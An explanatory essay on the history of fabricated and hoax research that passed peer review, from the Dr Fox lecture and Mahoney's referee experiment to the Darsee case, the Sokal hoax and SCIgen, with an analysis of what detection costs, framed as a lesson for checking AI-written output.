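# Fabricated research that passed expert peer review, and what it shows about checking AI output

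## What referees check and what they take on trust

In peer review, outside experts called referees judge a piece of research before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a committee gives it a prize. Over the past fifty years, referees have approved a number of papers with fabricated data, images or experiments, along with several that were deliberate nonsense. These cases have drawn new interest because people now face a similar task when they read a finished text from an AI system, such as an analysis or a complete research paper, and decide whether to believe it. How much the history of refereeing applies to that task depends first on what referees do.

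### From submission to decision

An editor first looks over each submitted manuscript and rejects many without sending them to referees. Smith (2006), who edited the medical journal BMJ for 13 years, reports in his critique *Peer review* that the BMJ rejected 60% of papers this way. For manuscripts that go forward, the editor usually picks two or three referees who work on the same topic or know the method. Authors can often suggest names. Large computer science conferences, which handle thousands of manuscripts at once, rely partly on software to match papers with referees.

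Editors can choose referees quite casually. Smith describes a "classic" system in which the editor reads the title, sends the paper to two friends who know something about the subject, and sends it to a third if they disagree. He calls this a pastiche but says it is close to systems he had seen in use. He also notes that referees agree on whether a paper deserves publication only slightly more often than they would by chance.

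Referees receive the manuscript with its figures, tables and reference list, and often a supplementary file. The tables mostly hold averages and test results that the authors computed from their data. A photograph of cells under a microscope may stand for a long series of experiments, and the authors chose it. Laboratory notebooks, instrument files and patient records normally stay with the authors. Many journals now ask authors to post their data or state where to find it, but editors seldom expect a referee to open the files. Editors ask referees whether the result is new, the methods suit the question, the conclusions follow and the writing is clear, but rarely whether the experiment took place. The referee answers and recommends that the editor accept, return or reject the paper, and the editor decides.

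Referees usually work unpaid and fit reviewing around their own jobs. They typically spend a few hours on a review and have some weeks to return it. An opinion article in the Jakarta Post, *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (2026), puts the worldwide total at more than 100 million hours a year. Few referees have had any training in reviewing. Smith says they learn by trial and error, or from an experienced colleague who may not be very good at it.

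A referee could request the raw data, repeat the analyses and look up every reference, but Smith describes such reviews as "vanishingly rare". The BMJ made it a condition of submission that its editors could ask for raw data. They used the right once or twice and found the examination difficult, expensive and slow. Smith contrasts this with the US Food and Drug Administration, which reserves the right to inspect the records behind an application for a new drug licence and sometimes does so. Research can be audited, but this takes money and legal power, which journals generally lack. Smith writes that peer review "works on trust". His essay is twenty years old and he is a declared critic of the system, but referees in most fields still read the paper and not the records. They do so even though editors who have obtained row-by-row data have found far more fabrication than the printed summaries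 revealed.

Checking even a reference list takes more care than it seems to, though anyone with library access can do it. In November 2026, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held back a report on correcting the scientific literature because some of its citations gave authors the wrong first names. They said in their *Statement on Publication of New Report on Maintaining the Reliability* (2026) that the cited works existed and supported the text. Their policy requires staff to verify every citation before publication, but a check earlier in the year had missed the mistakes.

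### Error, falsification, fabrication and hoax

False results have several causes, and the cause affects what a check can find. One is honest error. The Jakarta Post article describes a 2023 paper in *Nature* that, because of sampling errors, overstated how much forest had been replaced by rubber plantations. The referees missed the errors, and a correction appeared almost two years later, after other papers had cited the study 98 times.

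Falsification means altering real data or images, or selectively omitting some, so that they misrepresent what the researchers found. Fabrication means presenting data, images, sources or experiments that never existed. A hoax paper may also contain fabrications, but its authors know it is nonsense or invented, submit it to test or embarrass a journal, and later say so. The National Academies first proposed a definition of scientific misconduct in 1992 that covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but not honest error, and endorsed it again in 2017.

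These differences are nearly invisible in the paper itself. A table of invented averages can look exactly like a table of real ones, and readers can't see that an outlier was deleted. Evidence of intent comes from notebooks, emails and interviews, which a university can demand and a referee cannot. In their November 2026 guidance, *Corrections and Retractions*, the National Academies therefore want journals to judge a paper's reliability separately from the university's inquiry into who did what on purpose, with the two sides sharing information.

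A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers can no longer rely on a paper. The paper normally stays available, marked as retracted. STAT's *Mistakes happen in research papers. But corrections often don't* (2023) explains that guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, recommend a correction when only a small part of a paper has problems and a retraction when the flaws might affect the findings. Because a retraction is a judgement about the paper, it can follow from either fraud or an honest mistake.

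Retraction Watch, a news site that reports on retractions, keeps the fullest list of them. Its database opened in October 2018 with more than 18,000 papers and conference items going back to the 1970s, according to Taylor in *Retraction Watch Launches Its Database of Papers*. The total had passed 63,000 by February 2026, according to a guide that TUHH (2026), a technical university in Hamburg, wrote for its researchers. Retraction Watch put it at over 68,000 in its *Weekend reads* of 14 November 2026. The total grows unevenly because publishers sometimes retract hundreds of papers at once, and there were more than 10,000 retractions in 2023.

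These numbers are small relative to the whole literature. Citing STAT's summary of the National Academies' report, UA.News says in *National Academies call for faster corrections or retractions of scientific papers* that there were more than 5,000 retractions in 2025, that fewer than 0.22% of articles are retracted in any single year, and that retraction comes almost 2.4 years after publication on average. A rising count also doesn't establish that fraud is rising. The National Academies' *New Report Calls for Action to Protect Integrity in Research* (2017) listed closer scrutiny as one possible cause of the increase, and Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told The Scientist that more retractions mean "the record is being cleaned up".

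### Are referees gullible?

Research on deception offers two rather different accounts of why people accept falsehoods. Neither quite supports concluding from a list of accepted fabrications that experts will believe anything.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, set out truth-default theory in a 2014 article and later in the book *Duped* (2019). According to Levine, people believe the messages they receive and don't consider the possibility of deceit until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from somebody else. He considers this default efficient because most people are honest most of the time and a small number of prolific liars tell a large share of the lies, so constant suspicion would take a lot of effort and catch few lies. People are also poor at spotting lies from the message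 alone. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments with more than 24,000 judges and found that the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Outside the laboratory, Levine argues, people mostly discover lies afterwards, through physical evidence, other informants or a confession.

A competent fabrication gives a referee few of Levine's triggers for suspicion. The referee cannot see the author's face or hear their voice. Every author wants to publish, so motive does not distinguish honest authors from dishonest ones. The fabricator controls the whole account and can make it consistent.

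Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, thinks it is mostly wrong to call people gullible. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that people compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the reasons they are given, and keep track of who has proved competent and whose interests match their own. He points out that propaganda and advertising campaigns change far fewer minds than they are reputed to. In his view, when people misjudge a claim, they more often reject something true than accept something false.

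Refereeing gives Mercier some support, since referees reject many manuscripts and complain at length about the ones they let through. But a referee who objects to a small sample or an overstated conclusion still assumes that the sample existed. Editors ask referees to watch for poor work, which is a separate habit from watching for dishonesty.

The most important case here is a plausible manuscript from a respected laboratory. Levine and Mercier both predict that it will pass, but for different reasons. Levine thinks nothing prompts the referee to suspect deceit, while Mercier thinks the referee does check, and the manuscript passes because its author built it from what the field already expected. Their predictions should differ for an implausible claim from a stranger, which Mercier expects referees to doubt from the start. Even that case would not clearly separate the two accounts, because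 Levine counts a clash with known facts among the triggers for suspicion. Neither would expect much from telling referees to be more suspicious. Better evidence would help under both accounts, and simple arithmetic shows why suspicion does so little without it.

### What suspicion costs

A checker's detection rate is the share of false items they flag, and their false alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag. The detection rate means little by itself, because a referee who flagged every paper would reach 100%.

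In a made-up example, a journal receives 1,000 submissions, of which 20 are fabricated and 980 are honest. Its referees flag 30% of the fabricated manuscripts and 2% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Honest | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |
| All | about 26 | about 974 | 1,000 |

The referees make 6 correct accusations and about 20 wrong ones, so roughly three out of four accused authors are innocent. They also miss 14 fabrications. Review reduces the share of fabricated manuscripts from 2% of those submitted to 1.4% of those that pass, a fairly small improvement for a reader who takes acceptance as proof of honesty.

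At a journal whose referees never suspect anybody, they would misjudge only the 20 fabricated manuscripts. The vigilant referees misjudge 34, the 14 fabrications they missed plus the 20 manuscripts they wrongly accused. This illustrates Levine's efficiency argument, because if all mistakes count the same, the trusting referees do better even though they catch no fabrication.

Mistakes do not all count the same, of course. Write *p* for the share of submissions that are fabricated, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. Let *B* be the benefit of catching one fabrication and *C* the cost of one wrong accusation. Suspicion pays when

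*p* × *d* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*.

With the figures above, *B* has to be a little more than three times *C*. A clinical trial that doctors will act on easily meets this condition. It is harder to meet for a paper that few people will use, if an accusation can wreck a career. *C* also depends on what a flag leads to. A polite request for the data file does far less harm than an allegation of fraud, though it takes someone time to read the file.

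Adding referees does not remove the difficulty. Suppose two referees judge each manuscript independently, with the same error rates as before, and the editor acts if either one objects. They would catch about 10 of the 20 fabrications and wrongly accuse about 39 honest authors. The share of fabricated work matters much more. If 200 of the 1,000 submissions were fabricated, a single referee per paper with the same error rates would make 60 correct accusations and 16 wrong ones, and trusting every paper would produce more mistakes than acting on the referee's suspicions. A level of trust that suits one source of manuscripts may therefore be too high for a source with more fabrication.

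Nobody knows the true share for any journal. The Scientist cites meta-analyses from 2009 and 2021 with figures of 1.97% and 2.9% for falsification, fabrication or plagiarism. Those figures come from surveys of researchers about their own conduct, so they count researchers rather than manuscripts, and they probably miss some who didn't admit to misconduct. The 30% is also hypothetical, though referees have missed most of the errors deliberately planted in trials.

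### Which fabrications become known

We can't estimate the missing rates from the famous cases, because almost all of them are fabrications that referees approved. In this respect, the public record makes referees look worse than they are. In the earlier illustration, referees caught six of 20 fabrications, a detection rate of 30%. If other scientists eventually expose five of the 14 that passed, anyone who compiles the known cases will find five fabrications, all approved by referees, and an apparent detection rate of zero. The six that referees caught leave almost no trace, because referees' reports are usually confidential, a referee with doubts may recommend rejection on safer grounds such as a weak method, and the author is free to try another journal.

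The other nine fabrications have the opposite effect. They still pass for sound papers, so nobody counts their referees' failure. Prominent fabricated results are also more likely to be exposed, since those are the ones that other laboratories try to repeat, and readers may never learn of a problem even after editors have acknowledged it. STAT reports that editors at *Science* agreed in 2016 to publish corrections to two papers that the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne had co-authored, but never posted them, which the journal attributed to its own mistake.

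Case histories can still show how a particular fabrication got through, what the referees saw, and what finally exposed it. Measuring how often referees catch faults requires sending them manuscripts with known faults, which a few researchers began doing in the 1970s.

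## The first tests of referees and the Darsee case, 1973 to 1987

Leading scientists of the 1970s and 1980s mostly regarded fraud as too rare to worry about. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1968 of its "virtual absence" from the history of science. *Research Fraud Factors and Effects* (Bobys, 1983) quotes that phrase before discussing cases that contradict it. In a January 1987 editorial, Daniel Koshland, the editor of *Science*, wrote that 99.9999% of scientific reports were accurate and true, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Highs and Lows on the Fraud Frontier*. Taken literally, this means that only one report in a million was wrong, even counting honest mistakes. Nobody had data to support such a figure, and Koshland may have been exaggerating for effect.

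He wrote after several years of scandals. Congress had held hearings on fraud in biomedical research, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder, had threatened to cut off institutions that failed to monitor their staff. Time's *The latest research scandal raises some ugly questions* reported that many scientists still would not concede that cheating had increased significantly.

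People who held this view expected false results to be exposed when other laboratories failed to reproduce them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Critics fault flaws in some scientific research studies* reports the argument of Arthur Neufeld, who directed research at an eye institute in Boston, that this safeguard was weakening. He said that repeating an experiment often required equipment and training that only the original team had, and that scientists who expected nobody to check their work left details of their methods out of their papers. Readers who cannot repeat an experiment depend heavily on whoever examined the work before publication. Starting in 1973, a few researchers tested how well referees and educated audiences judged the material they were given.

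### The Dr Fox lecture

The earliest of these experiments used a lecture rather than a manuscript. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested the hypothesis that an impressive enough lecturer could make experienced learners feel they had learned something from a lecture with no real content (Knight, 1977, *The Dr. Fox Effect*). They hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, called him Dr Fox and gave him an impressive fictitious biography.

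His subject was "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", about which he knew nothing. He spoke for an hour and took questions for 30 minutes. The lecture consisted of double talk, contradictions, irrelevant jokes and references to unrelated topics. According to Armstrong's (1980) summary of the study, 55 people heard it over three sessions, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. In a questionnaire afterwards they called the lecture clear and stimulating, and none realised that it was nonsense.

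This study is weaker evidence about referees than its fame suggests. The listeners were professionals, but nothing indicates that they knew game theory, so we can't treat them as expert judges of the lecture. They also had no text to reread. The questionnaire mostly measured how much they liked the talk, which they could have enjoyed without believing much of it.

A follow-up experiment varied a lecture's content and its showmanship independently. Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* reproduces the summary. The 207 students rated the lecture and then took a 26-question test. When the delivery was dull, they gave higher ratings to lectures with more content. When it was lively, their ratings hardly changed with the content, although their test scores still did. Lively delivery also raised the test scores, so it was not simply a trick. Much later, in *The Doctor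 Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad repeated the original study with the original film and rejected the claim that the lecture had seduced people into thinking they had learned. The safest reading of the 1973 study is that a confident performance kept people from objecting, which is a weaker finding than that it convinced them.

### Mahoney's five manuscripts

The psychologist Michael Mahoney ran an experiment with actual referees, which he described in *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977). He wrote up a fictitious study in which some preschool children received toys as rewards for solving puzzles. The study supposedly tested whether they would lose interest in the puzzles once the rewards stopped. Behaviourist psychologists, who used rewards in classrooms and clinics, strongly denied that this happened. Mahoney picked 75 referees from a behaviourist journal's list and assumed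 that they shared this view.

All the referees read the same introduction and method, which one of the journal's associate editors had approved. Mahoney randomly gave each referee one of five versions of the rest. One group received results that favoured the behaviourist view. Another received the same graph with two labels and their data swapped, so that the results went against that view. A third group saw no results. The last two groups received ambiguous results, one with a discussion that favoured the view and the other with a discussion that went against it. Mahoney received 67 reviews and scored them from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 meant reject and 6 meant accept without changes.

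He had also made a typing error. The method section said the experimenters had divided eight children into three equal groups, which is impossible, and the tables that most referees saw showed 12. The last column of the table below converts his percentages into numbers of referees.

| Version of the manuscript | Rating of the method | Recommendation | Referees who pointed out the error |
|---|---|---|---|
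| Results favour the behaviourist view | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3 of 12 |
| Results go against it | 2.4 | 1.8 | 10 of 14 |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5 of 14 |
| Ambiguous results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 of 13 |
| Ambiguous results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4 of 14 |

Referees rated the same method almost two points higher when they liked the results. One who saw the favourable results found "little to criticize", while another who saw the opposite results hardly knew where to begin with the paper's problems. The referees also agreed with each other far less than they expected. They predicted agreement of 0.69 in their ratings of the method, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would give, but the actual figure was 0.03.

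The typing error is the most relevant to this history because it was a plain contradiction in the text. Only 29 of the 67 referees mentioned it. Those who disliked the results were nearly three times as likely to mention it as those who liked them, which suggests that people read more carefully when a result is unwelcome.

That conclusion needs caution, because the groups were tiny and the difference between 3 of 12 and 10 of 14 only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. Mahoney had not planned the comparison. The two groups with ambiguous results fit the pattern badly, since referees mentioned the error less often when the manuscript argued against the behaviourist view than when it argued for it. Referees who have decided to reject a paper also have more reason to list its faults, so some who liked it may have seen the error and not mentioned it. Mahoney also inferred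 his referees' opinions from the journal they worked for. But a later randomised trial with 210 referees, summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), supports his main finding.

Every manuscript in the experiment described children who did not exist, a fact Mahoney discusses less than one might expect. Some referees wrote several pages, and one calculated a statistical test by hand on the invented numbers. When Mahoney explained the deception and asked about it, four of the 57 who replied said they had been somewhat suspicious. Almost all the referees who harshly criticised the paper believed the experiment had taken place, which fits Levine's account of trust quite well.

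### Twelve published papers, submitted again

In a study published in 1982, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci submitted genuine work under false names. They took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, one from each of 12 respected journals. They replaced the names of the researchers and their institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and made cosmetic changes to the wording and tables. They then sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions and let referees see the authors' names.

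Three of the 38 editors and referees who handled the 12 papers each recognised one, and those three papers went no further. The other nine went through full review, and the journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, in many cases because of "serious methodological flaws". None objected that the findings were already known.

In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, Armstrong (1982) reports describing the plan for this study to 22 professors, most of whom edited leading journals, and asking them to predict the outcome. On average, they expected the journals to recognise 66% of the papers and to reject 42% of those they reviewed. The actual figures were 25% and 89%.

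Peters and Ceci found that referees rejected real research that earlier referees at the same journals had approved, so anyone who treats a rejection as evidence that work is unsound will make mistakes too. Mercier would expect roughly this result when readers don't know the author. The study did not test the opposite error, accepting fabrications, because the only falsehood in the manuscripts was the claim about who had written them, and catching it required remembering a particular article.

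Behavioral and Brain Sciences printed the study in a 1982 special issue with replies from dozens of researchers and editors. According to Armstrong's other 1982 article, *Is Review By Peers As Fair As It Appears?*, most thought the study important, but many objected to deceiving editors. Some editors in the experiment had withheld information from Peters and Ceci, and one had tried to wreck it by warning the others. Mahoney wrote in his reply that people had tried to have him fired over his 1977 study.

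The main dispute was over what caused the rejections. Armstrong considered two explanations, chance and prejudice against unknown authors. Chance is hard to exclude with so few papers. If a journal accepted one paper in five at random, it would accept at most one of nine about 44% of the time. If chance explains the rejections, the original acceptances were also partly luck.

Armstrong preferred prejudice as an explanation, and he found slight evidence for it. Both favourable referees had read the same paper, whose invented author had a common name, Wade Johnston, and supposedly worked at the University of North Dakota, the most reputable-sounding institution on the list. If the two favourable reviews had been distributed at random among the 18 referees, they would have fallen on the same paper about one time in 17. But another paper listing the same university was rejected, and the evidence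 rests on a single acceptance. A proper test would have sent out some of the papers under their original authors' names for comparison, much as later randomised trials of author status did.

Daniel Perlman replied with a pilot study suggesting that, within a given journal, articles from higher-status institutions were better. If so, referees have some reason to treat an author's institution as a hint about quality, though it misled them here. In a comment on *Is Review By Peers As Fair As It Appears?*, Martin Starr, who edited *Management Science*, said he thought the editors had chosen bad referees, because good ones would have recognised the papers or at least known that the findings were old. That is possible, but it would mean that nearly all of the 12 respected journals had chosen badly, and readers cannot tell a journal's good referees from its bad ones.

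Armstrong also asked how anyone could be sure that Peters and Ceci had done the study. They had promised some of the journals confidentiality, so they did not say which papers they had used or what the referees had written. There is no reason to think they hadn't done it, but readers had to trust them.

### John Darsee and his co-authors

While Peters and Ceci were trying to get their study published, a much larger deception came to light in medicine. John Darsee was a young heart researcher who had worked at Emory University in Atlanta and then at Harvard Medical School. In May 1981, colleagues in his Harvard laboratory who had begun to doubt his work watched him make recordings from a dog in one session and label them as if he had taken them over days and weeks. He admitted to that incident. Investigators later found that he had fabricated much of the data behind more than 100 publications,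 written with 47 co-authors. If Koshland's figure were right, it would take about 100 million reports to produce that many bad ones.

Darsee was caught by colleagues who worked beside him and could see what he did with the equipment, not by referees. Levine expects most lies to be discovered this way.

Others had already investigated Darsee's fraud, so two NIH scientists, Walter Stewart and Ned Feder, used his publications to examine how vigilant his referees, editors and co-authors had been (*The Integrity of the Scientific Literature*, 1987). They worked from the published articles, not raw laboratory data (Los Angeles Times, *Whistle-Blowers’ Tactics Against Nobel Laureate Raising Questions*), so they had much the same material as a referee would have.

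Stewart and Feder sorted what they found into two classes. The milder class covered lapses that might come from carelessness, such as errors, inconsistencies and honorary authorship, which means naming someone as an author who had little to do with the paper. The more serious class covered misleading statements and citations, unacknowledged sources of data and poor responses to charges of fraud. The Christian Science Monitor gives examples of captions that disagreed with the text and of papers that reused data from earlier ones without disclosing it.

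The most striking error was in a family tree that Darsee had published in a paper on a hereditary heart disease. Stewart noticed that it listed a 17-year-old with the disease as the father of four children, including an eight-year-old girl who would have been born when he was about nine (interview in Omni, 1989).

The Harvard Crimson reports that Stewart and Feder finished the study in 1983, sent it privately to about 100 leading researchers and submitted it to several journals. Some of Darsee's co-authors threatened to sue for libel. According to Discover, Stewart and Feder rewrote the paper about 100 times. *Study Sharpens Debate on Role of Co-Authors*, in The Scientist, noted that they described it to two congressional committees while their colleagues still could not read it. *Nature* published it on 15 January 1987, within days of Koshland's editorial. Powledge, in *Stewart-Feder (Finally)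 in Print*, took publication as a sign that the system works. That seems generous, because lawyers had delayed this criticism of published papers for more than three years.

Eugene Braunwald, a Harvard cardiologist and co-author of some of the papers, replied in the same issue that many of the errors were trivial. *Nature*'s editors partly agreed and questioned how far the findings applied to science in general. But they thought Stewart and Feder had at least shown that the papers did not fully explain their data.

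Both sides were partly right. A caption that disagrees with the text may be trivial by itself. Stewart and Feder had also chosen the publications of a known fabricator, without a comparison group of honest papers, and they were looking for errors and read for far longer than a referee usually does. Their study establishes that the errors could be found, but not how many a diligent referee would have found in ordinary work.

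### Why nobody questioned the family tree

The nine-year-old father in Darsee's family tree is an obvious error, and spotting it takes no knowledge of cardiology, but a reader has to compare two ages in the diagram to see it. A doctor looks at a family tree to see who has the disease and whether it passes from parent to child, and treats the ages as background information. The pattern of inheritance could therefore look believable to a doctor even though the ages were absurd.

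Mahoney's typing error gives a rough idea of how often referees fail to mention a contradiction. If a referee has a 25% chance of mentioning one in a paper whose results they like, two referees working independently will both fail to mention it 56% of the time. With the 71% that he found for unwelcome results, the figure falls to about 8%. His sample was small and came from another field, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they make the referees' silence less surprising, especially if cardiologists were ready to believe the paper's results.

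The co-authors are harder to excuse, because they could easily have asked Darsee for the patients' records. Honorary authorship partly explains why they didn't, since a person who has hardly worked on a paper is unlikely to check it. It also misleads referees. Several respected names on a manuscript suggest that several people have already examined the data, so each reader has less reason to look. Long author lists may have made Darsee's papers seem better checked than they were.

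A referee may have noticed the ages and put them down to a misprint, which would be the right guess in most papers. The study that Mahoney's referees read was invented, but the impossible number of children in it was an honest typing error unrelated to the invention. A referee would need to know how often such errors occur in honest work before treating them as signs of fabrication. Stewart and Feder recommended studying randomly chosen papers to find out.

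## Hoax papers, 1996 to 2018

Stewart and Feder had to work out the faults in Darsee's articles from the articles themselves, whereas a hoaxer chooses a paper's faults and can list them afterwards. Four hoaxes between 1996 and 2018 became much better known than the experiments of Mahoney or of Peters and Ceci. People have cited all four as proof that experts will approve nonsense, although in two of them no referee reported on the paper that became famous.

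### Alan Sokal and *Social Text*

In the spring of 1996, *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies, published an article in which the physicist Alan Sokal argued that quantum gravity had progressive political implications. It appeared in a special issue on the "Science Wars", a dispute over how far social forces shape scientific knowledge. Three weeks later, Sokal disclosed in the magazine *Lingua Franca* that the article was a parody. He explained in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that he had wanted to see whether a leading journal would publish nonsense that sounded good and flattered its editors' opinions.

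Sokal had filled the article with claims that few physicists or mathematicians could take seriously. He asserted, without argument, that physical reality is "at bottom a social and linguistic construct". He presented the "morphogenetic field", a New Age idea from Rupert Sheldrake, as a leading theory of quantum gravity, which even Sheldrake had never claimed. He linked the axiom of equality in set theory to feminist politics, although the axiom states only that two sets are identical if they have the same elements. He meant any undergraduate in physics or mathematics to see the joke. But every work he cited existed and every quotation was accurate, so an editor who checked all the references would have found no errors in them.

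No outside referee saw Sokal's article before *Social Text* published it. Bruce Robbins, one of the journal's editors at the time, wrote thirty years later in *Belittled Magazine* that the journal never used peer review and that the article got only four readings, all positive. He calls accepting it "a dumb mistake".

His co-editor Andrew Ross gave a fuller account in a message of 7 May 1996, which Windward (1996) reposted on another mailing list. According to Ross, the editors found the article "a little hokey" from the start and would have rejected it as outdated if a humanist had written it, but it interested them as a document of how a physicist might approach philosophy. They asked Sokal to cut much of the speculation and most of the footnotes, and he resisted. They then put off a decision until they planned the special issue, where they thought the article would fit. Ross described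 *Social Text* as a "non-refereed journal of political opinion and cultural analysis" and said its aims were far from those of a scientific journal.

In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, Sokal objected that parts of this chronology conflicted with the letters and emails he had kept, and that the explanation, if true, might be more damning than the original mistake. This second point was a fair criticism. Ross's account answers the charge that the editors took the article for good work, but it means that they printed something they thought weak because of who had written it. Robbins came close to admitting this in *On Being Hoaxed* in 1996, when he said they should have shown the article to a physicist instead of letting it pass as one physicist's awkward but "politically convenient" opinion. Sokal's real profession worked in his favour, whereas Peters and Ceci's invented authors may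 have suffered for their obscure institutions.

Sokal first presented the result as evidence that fashionable parts of the American academic left had become intellectually lazy. He was more careful a year later in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove* (Sokal, 1997), where he wrote that little follows from the mere fact of publication, which showed only that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" had neglected their duty. He based his broader claims on passages about mathematics and physics that he had quoted from prominent French and American intellectuals. Those passages may well be as silly as he says, but readers can check that without relying on the hoax.

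The literary scholar Stanley Fish raised an objection in the New York Times that applies to hoaxes in general. He argued that researchers must take their colleagues' reports on faith, and that only a reader with a "deep and corrosive attitude of suspicion" could have caught Sokal. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel replied in a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996). They agreed that a referee has to trust an experimental report, because the referee usually can't verify what happened. But Sokal offered an argument rather than an experimental report, and readers could judge all of it from the page, whatever he privately believed.

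Boghossian and Nagel's distinction is very useful for judging the later hoaxes. Approving a nonsensical argument reflects much worse on a reader than approving a table of invented numbers. This applies only if the reader knows the subject or is willing to call a difficult text nonsense. Steve Fuller, a sociologist with an article in the same special issue, admitted in *Lingua Franca* that he had not initially recognized Sokal's article as a hoax. He had attributed its oddities to a physicist's ignorance of the history of physics.

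### Why obscure writing can persuade

Fuller's mistake was a charitable one. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), Dan Sperber, a French cognitive scientist and frequent collaborator of Mercier's, explains how this kind of charity can go wrong. When people speak to us, we ordinarily assume they have something worth saying, and we look for a meaning that would justify the effort of listening. We soon give up if a stranger says something we can't follow, but if we regard the speaker as an authority, we are more likely to blame ourselves and keep trying.

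Sperber argues that readers can take difficulty in an admired author's work as a sign of depth, because they assume a great thinker would have put a simple idea simply. Any interpretation they find after a long struggle raises their opinion of the author. Admirers also see one another making the effort, and each treats the others' respect as further evidence of depth, even if none of them has understood the text.

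People who reason this way are not exactly credulous, since everyone accepts half-understood statements from doctors or physicists and usually benefits. But obscurity makes misplaced trust hard to discover, because a vague falsehood rarely conflicts with anything the reader knows.

Kimmo Eriksson, a Swedish mathematician, tested a related effect in *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012). He recruited 200 people online who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research, and showed them the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. He gave one abstract an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Participants tended to judge the research better when its abstract included the equation. Differences between the papers could not explain this, because some participants saw the equation in the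 first abstract and others in the second.

Eriksson found the effect among people with degrees in the humanities, the social sciences and other fields such as education, but not among those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. The equation apparently impressed people who could not tell whether it belonged there. His participants were not referees, though, and they saw only abstracts. With 200 people spread over several fields, he could also have missed a small effect among the scientists.

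### The Bogdanov brothers

Sokal's critics and defenders largely agreed that the editors should have asked a specialist. Specialists did review the work of Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, French twins who had become famous for presenting science programmes on television. They earned doctorates at the University of Burgundy, Grichka in mathematics in 1999 and Igor in theoretical physics in 2002. They also published several papers about the beginning of the universe, some in respected journals such as *Classical and Quantum Gravity* and *Annals of Physics*.

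In October 2002 a rumour spread among physicists that the Bogdanov twins had written these papers as a hoax on physics. *D'une affaire aux autres*, a French study of the Sokal affair, mentions this attempt to launch a "Reverse Sokal Affair". The twins denied the rumour and went on defending their papers as serious physics.

Physicists who now read the papers closely, including John Baez, found correct technical terms joined into sentences with no discernible meaning. In one paper, the brothers linked the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings to the singularity at the origin of the universe. The editors of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* conceded that the article they had published did not meet the journal's standards. Roman Jackiw, an MIT physicist who had approved Igor's thesis, told the *New York Times* that its ideas might make sense. He said he asked only for some originality and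 familiarity with the jargon.

If the brothers were sincere, there was no deceit for a referee to detect. But the referees knew the field and, like the editors of *Social Text*, had the whole argument in front of them. Quantum gravity had several competing approaches and no experiments to decide between them, so a referee who couldn't follow a passage could reasonably put it down to an unfamiliar approach. A handful of papers can't show how often this happens in physics, but they are some evidence that the weakness Sokal exposed isn't peculiar to cultural studies.

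### SCIgen and the papers that nobody wrote

In 2005 three graduate students at MIT, Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, wrote a program that generates nonsense computer science papers, complete with graphs, figures and citations. On the program's web page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, they say they aim to maximize amusement rather than coherence.

SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, a list of rules for replacing placeholders with words or more placeholders. "Context-free" means that the program can apply a rule wherever its placeholder occurs, whatever words surround it. The small grammar below is made up for illustration and isn't part of SCIgen.

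| Placeholder | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| SENTENCE | We VERB that THING and THING are RELATION. |
| VERB | confirm; argue; disprove |
| THING | NOUN; ADJECTIVE NOUN |
| NOUN | hash tables; access points; redundancy; fault tolerance |
| ADJECTIVE | probabilistic; wireless; scalable |
| RELATION | incompatible; largely equivalent; never at odds |

The program starts with SENTENCE and replaces it with "We VERB that THING and THING are RELATION." It replaces VERB with "argue". The first THING becomes ADJECTIVE NOUN and then "probabilistic hash tables", and the second becomes NOUN and then "redundancy". Finally, it replaces RELATION with "incompatible", which produces "We argue that probabilistic hash tables and redundancy are incompatible."

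Each THING can be filled in 16 ways, so this grammar yields 3 × 16 × 16 × 3 = 2,304 sentences, all grammatical. No rule depends on what the program has already written, so the program may next write that the same two things are largely equivalent.

SCIgen has a much larger grammar, with rules for whole papers as well as sentences. MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals* compares it to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks in a story. A reader who samples single sentences finds real technical terms in correct English, but the nonsense becomes obvious once the reader tries to connect two sentences. Text from modern language models mostly doesn't have this weakness.

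Stribling told MIT News that the students were tired of emails from conferences asking for papers. They sent two generated papers to one of these conferences, the World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics. The organisers rejected one and accepted the other, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy", as a non-reviewed paper. They had assigned three referees, but none had returned an opinion. The acceptance shows that the organisers were willing to accept a paper without review, but not how a referee would have judged "Rooter".

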